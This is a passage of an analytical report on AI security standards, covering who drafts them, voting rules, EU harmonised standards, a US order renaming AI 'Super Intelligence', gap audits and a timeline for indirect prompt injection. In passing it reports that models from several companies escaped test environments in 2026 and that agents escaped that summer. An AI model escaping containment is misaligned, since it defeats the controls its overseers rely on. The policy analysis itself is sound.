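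Companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how their own products are attacked and which defences they could build. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, treats expertise as one of three tests of a good standards process, because nobody can check compliance objectively unless a standard is specific and technically feasible. ETSI's requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" fails that test. British officials drafted the text that brought the requirement to ETSI.

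The defenders can add that most of these documents are voluntary, so engineers could ignore one that listed threats they thought imaginary.

### The case that attendance decides

Critics' first objection is the cost of taking part. The IETF lets anyone join a mailing list or submit a draft for free, but charges for its meetings. The W3C charges member organisations a fee based on their revenue and country, but invited experts don't pay it. Salaries are probably the larger expense, since a standard can take years to write. A company can count that time as product development, while a charity has to find a donor to fund it. In 2023 the UN human rights office asked standards bodies to make it easier for civil society to take part, so it evidently doesn't think letting anyone join is enough.

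ISO and IEC earn royalties from their standards and charge for access to most of them, so a patients' group might have to buy a standard to find out whether it mentions patients. ETSI's standards are free.

The authors' affiliations give a rough idea of who does the writing.

| Document | Authors or developers | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent authorisation draft, Kasselman and colleagues | 6 authors | Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta |
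| Agent security draft, Ni and colleagues | 5 authors | Huawei (3); the only other affiliation is CESI, a Chinese standards institute |
| Agent use cases draft, Reddy and colleagues | 3 authors | Nokia and China Mobile |
| WebMCP | A W3C community group | Microsoft and Google lead the development |
| NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy | 5 authors | NIST (1), MITRE (4) |
| NIST's 2025 attack catalogue | A joint team | NIST and its AI Safety Institute, Northeastern University, Cisco, the UK AI Security Institute |

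Of the 14 people who wrote the three IETF drafts, 12 work for companies. None of the 14 lists a university, a consumer group, a civil liberties organisation or an employer from a poor country. By contrast, NIST's 2019 document has mostly government and non-profit authors, and only one of the five institutions in its 2025 document is a company.

The sample is small, and the three IETF drafts are individual proposals that no working group has adopted. It shows who had time to propose something, but it doesn't show that company authors leave out threats that would embarrass their employers. The draft by Kasselman et al. doesn't address the harm to the colleagues in the calendar, but neither does the NIST catalogue, which government staff helped to write, so company authorship can't fully explain the omission.

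A little evidence supports the critics, though. Only the W3C guide clearly covers those colleagues. Onofri and Corti, the two people who have argued for its approach in print, work for the W3C and an Italian research foundation, neither of which sells AI agents.

### One country, one vote

International bodies try to offset the influence of money by giving votes to countries. In the ISO and IEC committee on AI, each participating country has one vote, whatever its size.

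Suppose 30 participating countries vote, 22 in favour and 8 against, and nobody else votes. The draft has 73% support, more than the two thirds it needs, but it fails because 27% of the votes are against it and the limit is a quarter. Eight small countries could therefore block a draft that the largest economies all want.

But they would be voting on a text that somebody else wrote. A country with no AI security specialists to send can reject a draft much more easily than it can add a missing threat. According to the 2024 paper, the committee responds to market needs that its members demonstrate through approved proposals, so a threat that no member proposes never comes to a vote. National delegations can also include company employees, so a country's position isn't necessarily separate from its industry's.

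ETSI is further from the one-country model because companies join it directly. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. Later that year, EU Regulation 2022/2480 gave national standards bodies alone the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission. The regulation is good evidence that legislators thought corporate voting power was a problem, but weaker evidence about AI security, since it covers standards of every kind.

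Giving governments more control might not improve the process. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has sought a larger role in AI standards. The 2024 paper reports criticism that the agency's procedures are too weak to keep out poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including major US companies, have left. The paper favors ISO and IEC. It also notes that another candidate, the engineers' association IEEE, draws a disproportionate share of its participants from the US.

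### Speed against legitimacy

Consulting everyone makes the standards process slow. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. By contrast, AI agents went from two paragraphs in NIST's catalogue to a separate index in 20 months.

The 2024 paper suggested AI safety institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, as a way around this. By August 2024 there were institutes in the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada, and the EU's AI Office did similar work. The paper argued that the institutes had technical staff and the credibility of a public body, already worked with one another, and could bring together companies and researchers in their own countries. The institutes also didn't depend on income from selling standards.

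It compared three groups of countries that might write standards together. "Responsiveness" means keeping up with changes in AI. "Legitimacy" means that a broad range of people take part, that no industry captures the process, and that the relevant countries endorse the result.

| Who writes the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
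| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, including Brazil, Egypt and India | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

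These ratings are judgements, and the paper doesn't test them against past standards. The low score for expertise in the last row is the most debatable, because the committee includes the US, the UK and most of the other countries that score "high" in the first row. Adding Egypt doesn't remove any other country's experts, and though it may make a precise text harder to agree on, that affects speed rather than expertise.

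The institutes have since influenced security texts by a more modest route than any of the three. Staff from the American and British institutes helped write NIST's 2025 catalogue, and Japan's institute published its own framework for responding to AI incidents. The British and American governments also renamed their institutes in 2025, to the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation respectively.

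The paper suggested incident response as a subject for the US and China, so it is a useful check on the paper's scheme. Instead, three agencies of one government published the guidance on control incidents within months of NIST's workshop. A slower process that included the businesses AI agents break into might have given those businesses more help.

### A word changed by order

The fastest change to the vocabulary of AI security came from the US president and involved no standards body. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI".

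*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea of renaming AI to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". In December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled users of his social network, Truth Social, on options including "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that the name would be "Super Intelligence" in all US documents and, he hoped, in the world's. A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to change their documents and positions to match.

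After the speech, Trump asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The order cites no other consultation. This falls far short of the IETF's or the W3C's standards for a decision process, because the voters chose themselves and nobody had to answer objections. Stanciuc also notes that the copy of the order Trump posted online carried the signatures of six technology leaders, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

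The order covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts, as far as the law permits. Agencies must also stop acknowledging the old terms where the rule applies. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. It does this by defining SI as what the existing statute calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

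### Reasons and objections

The order's main reason for changing the name is that the old one understates what the technology can do. It argues that today's leading systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence, and that they help people achieve things in science and medicine that used to be impossible. Trump has added that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hendrix suspects another motive, that the administration wants to appear dominant.

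The order's argument has some merit. John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and nobody choosing a name today would base it on the computers of 1955. Governments also often name things without a consensus process. And because the order used a definition already in law, agencies didn't have to work out immediately which systems it covered.

The new name, "super intelligence", already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art". Researchers and companies mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, cites experts who consider the official term more aspirational than accurate.

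The borrowed definition makes this worse because it covers systems that make predictions for objectives people have set. A spam filter does this, so it now counts as "super intelligence" in US government documents, even though the order's reasons are about the most advanced systems.

Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in the older sense. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill that defines "artificial superintelligence" by what a system can do. The table compares the definitions.

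| Term | What it covers | Is a spam filter included? |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" in US law | Systems that predict, recommend or decide, for objectives people set | Yes |
| "Super Intelligence" in the order | The same systems | Yes |
| "Superintelligence" in the technology industry | Usually a hypothetical system that goes beyond human abilities | No |
| "Artificial superintelligence" in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Systems that match or exceed human abilities across many tasks, or could easily be modified to, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No |

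If the bill passed and the order stayed in force, one part of the government would publish advice on securing "SI" while another supervised the destruction of "artificial superintelligence". An engineer skimming a purchasing form might confuse the two terms, though a lawyer could tell them apart.

Some politicians have refused to accept the federal government's rebranding of AI as "superintelligence" (SI). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for large language models close to or beyond real superintelligence. Giella (2026) reports both responses in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and also reports that Trump called people who still use the old term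 "the enemy".

### Two vocabularies at once

Giella reported on 6 December that officials had mostly complied but that both terms still appeared on the same pages. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme to protect the AI supply chain, as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times further down. Six of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement of "Super Intelligence" awards have "AI" in their titles. The second example is weaker because researchers probably chose those titles earlier, and an agency can't easily rename someone's project. Neither example suggests that anyone misunderstood which technology was meant.

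The bigger risk comes later, when organisations have to work with both terms. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that federal documents will use "SI" while state laws, contracts, supplier questionnaires and organisations' own policies continue to use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in one setting and not in another. Wiley similarly warns about federal terms diverging from international industry standards.

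The meanings match for now, but that could change. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of SI and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. News outlets don't seem to have reported a proposal by early December, and Giella was still giving the borrowed definition on 6 December. Kratsios may have submitted something that the White House hasn't published.

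A new definition of SI could change what a standards document covers without anyone editing it. The October guidance explains how organisations should handle an "SI control incident". If a later law limited SI to highly capable systems, and readers applied that meaning to the guidance, it might no longer cover a simple agent that changed a calendar's privacy setting. Wiley expects the review to also cover the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards.

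NIST adopted the new term within six weeks of the order. Wiley reports that NIST posted a notice saying it was updating its communications to include the term. NIST's invitation to its May workshop had called the subject "AI Incident Management", but the report it published on 2 November is about "SI Incident Management". The draft of the new attack catalogue, also in the new wording, followed a week later.

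In its announcement of that draft, NIST describes the terminology as consistent with the research literature and hopes it will give other standards "a common language". But the literature uses the term AI for these systems, as do ETSI's baseline and ISO/IEC 22989, and the order doesn't bind the bodies that publish those standards. A European committee that wants to reuse a definition from the American draft will have to change the wording first. US officials who contribute to international committees may have the reverse problem if they have to propose text in words that the committee doesn't use.

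The damage is limited because the names of the attacks haven't changed. "Data poisoning" and "prompt injection" still mean what they meant in September. The labels in the 2025 catalogue begin with "NISTAML", for adversarial machine learning, so NIST has no reason to renumber them under the order. A security team can still match a test report to an attack, but it will have a harder time finding older guidance, since a search for "SI incident" won't find documents that say "AI incident".

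Some companies have taken up the term. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the term on a call with Meta's investors. A word can spread without a standards body's approval, and standards writers may eventually have to define it because their readers use it.

### From a seat to a sentence

Attendance lists and affiliation counts can show that companies write many of the drafts, but showing influence requires tracing whose proposals survive into the final text. A few cases in AI security are documented well enough to try this, and not all of them suggest that companies' proposals prevailed.

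The British government had the clearest influence, since its requirements hardly changed after they reached ETSI. People who answered its consultation had influenced the draft before that, but officials chose which comments to accept. The companies and countries that took part later may have agreed with the text, or few of them may have wanted to renegotiate its 72 provisions.

WebMCP shows that a concern can get a good hearing and still have little effect. Jones got his reply, but the draft specification published soon afterwards still left the security advice to a linked document. A browser maker can release a feature without the W3C's agreement, so its influence doesn't depend on how many people it sends to meetings.

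Standards groups sometimes adopt a text because hardly anyone is paying attention. The W3C's Security Interest Group adopted Jones's own threat model for AI in the browser without objection, which formally counted as consensus. People raised doubts about its scope only later.

In these cases, the people with the most influence had either written the first complete draft or controlled the product or agency that would use the words. Money and government authority both help with this. The order on "super intelligence" is an extreme example of government influence. It changed what American agencies call the technology within weeks, but it hasn't added a threat to any list or removed one.

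A handful of cases can't show how often this happens. The IETF and the W3C keep most of their drafts and discussions in public, so a researcher could record who proposed each change to a set of security texts and whether it reached the final version. That would be much harder at ISO, where committees do most of their drafting in private.

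## Whether the standards are used

Including a threat in a standard achieves little if nobody acts on the standard. Some standards writers expect voluntary standards to change practice because engineers want guidance and, as DSIT argued, companies can use compliance to reassure customers. Sceptics think most companies do little more than laws, contracts or auditors require.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "adopting" a standard can mean at least four things:

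- A national standards body makes the text a national standard.
- Another document cites it.
- A company claims to follow it.
- Engineers build a system differently because of it.

Only the last of these makes a system safer, and it is the hardest to observe.

Developers have a stronger reason to follow protocols than guidance. A browser that ignores the agreed format for requesting a web page won't load any pages, so its developers follow that part of the standard without legal pressure. But this only works for behaviour that other software can detect, and a browser would still load pages if its developers skipped the Security Considerations section.

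On whether guidance is followed, the evidence above slightly favours the sceptics. Most providers of language models still relied on API keys in March 2026, and the companies whose agents escaped that summer had apparently neglected ordinary security advice. But Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number although no law required it to.

### How a standard gains legal force in Europe

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It also lists problems that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. In this case, legislators wrote the first list of threats, and the standards committee had to work from it.

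The Act doesn't specify how much security is "appropriate". The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which go through these steps:

1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a request. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, including cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't write the text.
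3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. This stage is called the enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the standard can then presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

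According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would otherwise have to show that its security is appropriate. If it has followed a harmonised standard, a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong.

Each harmonised standard needs an annex that links its clauses to the Act and lists any relevant requirements it doesn't cover. The Commission also wants "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks doesn't provide them.

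The calendar agent from earlier sections probably isn't a high-risk system, so its developer would have no legal reason to follow such a standard. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose language models, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

### The cybersecurity standard is late

CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282* is supposed to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The prefix "pr" means that it isn't yet a European Standard. Its catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

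In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the AI Act standards due that August would take until 2026. Two months later, the Commission issued its new request with a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. The cybersecurity draft was due to reach the enquiry stage that month but did not reach it until 7 May 2026. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July.

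To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on AI Act standards if the enquiry has a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so if a national body pointed out a missing threat in the summer of 2026, the committee could publish the standard before answering the objection. Consensus on the standard would then be weak, although companies will have a strong legal reason to follow it.

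The first standard approved under the AI Act covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the two bodies approved EN 18286 in June 2026 and that ANEC, a consumer organisation, had contributed from the beginning. The standard became applicable about four months later, on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If the cybersecurity standard comes out on time and the Commission acts as quickly, companies could rely on it from about May 2027.

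The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication date, which leaves little room for further delay. The Commission could extend the request, though. It issued the 2025 request partly because the work under the 2023 one was late.

The European Union has also postponed the legal duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, giving providers of stand-alone high-risk systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules is now August 2028.

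Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply with Article 15 from August 2026 with no harmonised cybersecurity standard to follow. But the postponement also delays the best test of the sceptics' view, because nobody can see how much legal backing changes the way companies secure their AI systems until the duties apply.

### What the draft would ask of a company

Under prEN 18282, a company would describe its system and circumstances, identify vulnerabilities and threats, and decide which risks matter. It would then choose measures, test them and document the results. The draft separately covers each of the five problems named in the Act, with clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

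The draft covers threats to generative AI in about a page, without that breakdown, and data and model poisoning in about five. This difference probably reflects the Act's list, which doesn't mention prompt injection. The draft also defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", so a different standard would have to cover an agent that makes a calendar public without anyone's interference.

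Legal backing won't remove the problem of paperwork. A company that can't reasonably use a particular technique can choose another and justify the choice in its documentation. The Commission's request also lets providers assess their own systems in some cases, so the same company could write the justification and judge whether it was good enough.

### Why ETSI's standard doesn't give the same protection

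Following EN 304 223, a European Standard on AI security, may help a company meet Article 15 of the AI Act, but it doesn't by itself give a presumption of conformity. ETSI didn't write the standard in response to the standardisation request for the AI Act, and the standard has no annex linking its provisions to the Act. Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists "None" under "Directives or regulations".

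In a May 2025 talk, *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025) said that ETSI "has not been invited to address" the Commission's request. The Commission's documents confirm that its 2023 request and the 2025 replacement went only to CEN and CENELEC.

ETSI still has some influence. Under the 2025 request, CEN and CENELEC must take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, notably on cybersecurity, and report on how they have done so. But prEN 18282 has no normative references (other documents that a user must apply), so a company could follow all of it without opening ETSI's standard.

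It isn't clear why the Commission left ETSI out. ActuIA, a French AI news site, described ETSI's "lesser role" in the first draft request alongside the Commission's wish to limit foreign influence on standards in key areas, including cybersecurity. That may have been a reason in 2022, but in February 2025 the Commission included ETSI in a request on cybersecurity for ordinary digital products (*Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025).

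Cadzow argued that ETSI's work was still "valid to the AI Act" and that its baseline matched most of the Act's requirements. A company could use ETSI's comparison as supporting evidence, but a regulator wouldn't have to accept it.

| | EN 304 223 | EN 18286 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Baseline security for AI systems | Quality management for the AI Act | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems |
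| Publisher | ETSI | CEN and CENELEC | CEN and CENELEC |
| Written for the AI Act request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stage | Published | Published in 2026 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Reference in the Official Journal for the AI Act | No | Yes, since October 2026 | Not yet |

Small companies may still prefer ETSI's text because it is free, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft of the other standard. People may be able to get harmonised standards through a request under EU transparency rules, since in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

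In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute. If it becomes law, documents written outside CEN and CENELEC might gain legal recognition more easily.

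### International standards and certificates

ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to security threats against AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so companies can't be certified against it. It wouldn't automatically count under the AI Act either. In its standardisation request, the Commission warns against basing harmonised standards on international ones unless they fit the Act's purpose and approach.

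The Commission has already rejected one international standard for this purpose, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

Auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which gives the companies something to show their customers. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, includes a 2025 companion standard for the auditing organisations. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. About eighteen months later, it was among the companies whose models had escaped from test environments. The certificate covers how a company manages AI and doesn't guarantee that a test environment will contain a model.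 The escapes therefore don't prove that the certificate was worthless, but they do show that customers can infer little from one.

Advertisements for certification are even weaker evidence of use. The web catalogue that lists prEN 18282 invites visitors to contact "accredited certification bodies for this standard" and shows sponsored entries for three, although the draft warns readers not to call it a European Standard.

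### What national adoption and citations show

National bodies quickly adopted EN 304 223. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026, both within a month of ETSI adopting the text. Slovenia's version is still in English.

National bodies are expected to adopt every European Standard, so this speed isn't a sign of demand. A long list of adopting countries would likewise mostly show that they had followed the procedure. In its September 2025 draft, ETSI proposed giving national bodies three months to announce this standard and another six to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

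Citations can also mislead about who influenced whom. The same draft lists 25 documents as useful background, and Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM wrote or co-wrote six of them. If Google's security practices match parts of the standard, one explanation is that ETSI drew on Google's framework. To tell whether the standard changed Google's practices, a researcher would need to know what Google did before the standard existed.

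### When governments and customers insist

A voluntary standard can become compulsory outside the EU's system of harmonised standards. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) describes how Australia used EN 303 645, ETSI's earlier standard for internet-connected consumer devices. Since 4 March 2026, manufacturers and suppliers have had to meet rules based on it. Like EN 304 223, EN 303 645 grew out of a British code of practice, which makes it a useful precedent, but it only shows that governments can turn such a text into law. A smart doorbell is easier to check than a language model, because an inspector can see whether every unit comes with the same password.

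Government purchasing can have a similar effect without a new law for the whole market. US federal agencies already have to apply controls from NIST's SP 800-53 to their own systems, so NIST's AI overlays could reach suppliers through those agencies' contracts. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers bidding for some contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security. A company that wants such a contract has a reason to get the certificate even if it doesn't think the controls are worth the money.

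Insurers could also put pressure on companies to follow a standard by charging less to those that do. They would be well placed to find out whether the standard works, because they see what customers say about their security and what they later claim for. But a discount alone would show only that an insurer expected fewer losses.

### How to tell whether practice has changed

Opinion surveys can't show whether companies use the standards. The respondents who supported DSIT's plan commented on a draft, before anyone could use the final code. Asking companies whether they follow a standard would be more relevant, but they may overstate their compliance, and if a security vendor pays for the survey, it may benefit from alarming results. It would be better to ask companies for a specific record, such as the dated log of training data sources that ETSI recommends, and count how many can produce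 it.

Security outcomes are harder to compare. Careful companies are probably more likely to follow a standard, so they might have fewer incidents even if the standard had no effect. Comparing the same company before and after adoption avoids part of this problem, but the company may have switched models in the meantime, and attackers will have learned new techniques.

The AI Act could allow a better comparison. From December 2027, software that ranks job applicants will have to meet Article 15, while similar software that sorts customer complaints generally won't. Researchers could try the same attacks on both kinds of product before the deadline and again a year after it. If the hiring software improved much more, the law and its standard would be a likely reason. The researchers would have to start soon, because companies that prepare early will change their products before anyone has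 tested them.

Such a comparison would test whether following a standard makes an AI system harder to attack, as supporters of both routes mostly assume. Documented uptake is modest. National bodies have adopted EN 304 223, standards bodies cite one another's work, some companies hold management certificates, and the Commission has recognised a quality management standard for the AI Act.

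## What the standards leave out and whether they keep pace

A company that follows a standard closely can still be exposed to threats the standard leaves out. Some people think standards bodies should write more standards, and write them faster. Others doubt that a fixed document can ever suit a technology whose weaknesses change every few months. Both groups cite studies of what the standards omit, so it matters how those studies identified the gaps.

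### Three searches for gaps

The earliest of three such studies is a review for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) listed the published and planned standards of the main European and international bodies and judged how well these protected the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems and supported wider qualities such as transparency. They assigned no scores, so the gaps they identified rest on their own judgement. Cadzow now chairs ETSI's committee for securing AI, so this is partly an insider's view.

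ENISA's 2023 report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* argued that AI is essentially software, so general security standards already cover much of it if someone explains how to apply them. It still found that standards lacked good measures and test procedures for machine learning, and that organisations rarely traced where their data and model components had come from. It also found that no standard adequately described what an auditor of AI systems needs to know about cybersecurity. Standards bodies have since filled part of that last gap with a 2025 companion to ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that carry out audits.

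Some gaps needed more research before committees could fill them. Bezombes and colleagues thought that research on data poisoning and altered inputs was too immature to standardise fully, and they recommended funding it. Their table of example attacks doesn't include prompt injection, which became a leading concern within months.

Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) wrote *Review of EU and international standards* for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on securing AI in devices such as drones and self-driving cars. They collected 886 standards from five technical committees, 734 published and 152 in draft. They screened the titles for subjects such as robustness and cybersecurity, read the scope statements of those that remained, and discussed the shortlist with the project's coordinator. This left 28 published standards and four drafts, less than 4% of the total.

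This doesn't prove that 96% of standards ignore AI security. Mavroyiannos and colleagues don't define a gap, and they dropped standards that were of little use to their project. Some of the committees also write standards on encryption or general software testing, which nobody would expect to cover AI. The search didn't include NIST, OWASP, the IETF or the W3C.

Screening by title can also miss relevant standards. Bezombes and colleagues point out that quality standards cover "data manipulation", which includes data poisoning, without mentioning poisoning or AI. Someone looking for AI terms would probably discard them.

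The GuardAI review selected two standards for close study, both on the robustness of neural networks. The text of one, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, dates from 2021. In 2023, the ENISA review said this document would probably need regular updates, but GuardAI was still working from the 2021 text in 2026.

### An audit that put numbers on the gaps

Madhavan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure gaps directly in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*. Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's ALTAI checklist for trustworthy AI, and a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They found 136 "security concerns", which they defined as recommendations or policies that could compromise security if implemented as written.

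For each concern, the researchers rated probability from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. A small change in judgement can determine whether a concern counts as high risk. A concern with "occasional" probability (3) and "moderate" severity (2) scores 6 and doesn't count as high risk. If the researchers rate its probability as "likely" (4) instead, it scores 8 and does.

The paper's best-known result is that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed". That figure is the share of the concerns found in the framework that the researchers rated high or extremely high, so it measures how serious they thought their own findings were. It doesn't mean that the framework covers only about 31% of the risks to AI systems. Coverage can't be calculated from this result because nobody listed the threats the framework should have covered.

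The percentages also don't match the counts that Madhavan and colleagues give in their detailed discussion of each document.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from these counts | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% in the abstract, 56.41% in the discussion |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
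| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

One of the paper's tables also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The detailed counts for the three documents are almost equal, so they give little support to the paper's ranking of the ICO toolkit as worst and NIST's framework as best.

Madhavan and colleagues agreed well on which passages raised a concern. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.90. This doesn't show that they would independently have given the same ratings for probability and severity, and they settled differences in coding by discussion. Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, taking about 65 minutes each on average, and their answers led the researchers to exclude 12. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that they may have missed some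 concerns.

The researchers' examples also stretch their definition of a "security concern". They tie the term to unauthorised access or exposed data, but illustrate some of the concerns with the British exam-grading algorithm of 2020 and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Both cases caused serious harm without a security breach. The researchers acknowledge that the EU and ICO documents weren't written as security standards, but tested them as security guidance because they believe many organisations use them that way.

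The audit ended in May 2024, and NIST changed its guidance two months later. It added a profile for generative AI with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The profile covers prompt injection, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes. The audit was therefore partly out of date when it appeared in February 2025, and NIST has since begun revising the framework itself.

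Its most useful result is a breakdown of the concerns by type. Of the 78 concerns in the NIST framework, 32 were "under-defined processes", such as poor guidance on logging or no clear way for outsiders to report a problem. Another 20 came from vague wording, such as "acceptable limits" with no definition of what is acceptable. Readers can check these concerns against the framework's text without accepting any of the scores.

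### Timing one threat

Indirect prompt injection is a good test of how quickly standards writers close gaps because its first full description has a clear date. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, when most examples were of the direct form. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, and the table counts calendar months from their paper.

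| Date | What happened | Months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection | 0 |
| August 2023 | OWASP puts prompt injection first in its first Top 10 for LLM applications and includes the indirect form | 6 |
| January 2024 | NIST publishes the first finished edition of its attack catalogue, which has a section on it | 11 |
| July 2024 | NIST's generative AI profile covers prompt injection | 17 |
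| March 2025 | Vassilev and colleagues give the indirect form its own identifier in the second edition | 25 |
| December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223, which names the indirect form in its introduction | 34 |
| November 2026 | NIST publishes a draft with a separate index of attacks on agents | 45 |

Naming the threat was fairly quick, taking volunteers six months and NIST, a government institute, eleven. NIST published its first draft in March 2023, a few weeks after the paper by Greshake and colleagues, and took comments until 30 September, as Mitchell (2023) reports in *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’*. The comment period took up nearly seven of the ten months between the draft and the finished edition. The wait may have helped, because NIST would have had little time to incorporate the new research into an edition completed that spring.

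NIST is now moving faster. It received more than 80 substantive comments on securing AI agents in March 2026, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026). It published the draft with the agent index eight months later. The public has 39 days to comment on that draft, compared with 206 days for the 2023 draft. The shorter period will not satisfy critics who already think that only well-funded organisations can take part.

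Turning the name into a requirement has taken much longer. After 34 months, the European Standard still had no provision that named the attack.

Updating the lists faster wouldn't necessarily have prevented much. The threat behind EchoLeak was already well known when Microsoft learned of the vulnerability, almost two years after the paper by Greshake and colleagues.

One threat can't show how standards perform in general. Indirect prompt injection is also a biased example, because it turned out to be important. Researchers describe many attacks that never matter outside a laboratory, and a committee that waits a year avoids writing requirements for some of them.

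### NIST's proof about safeguards

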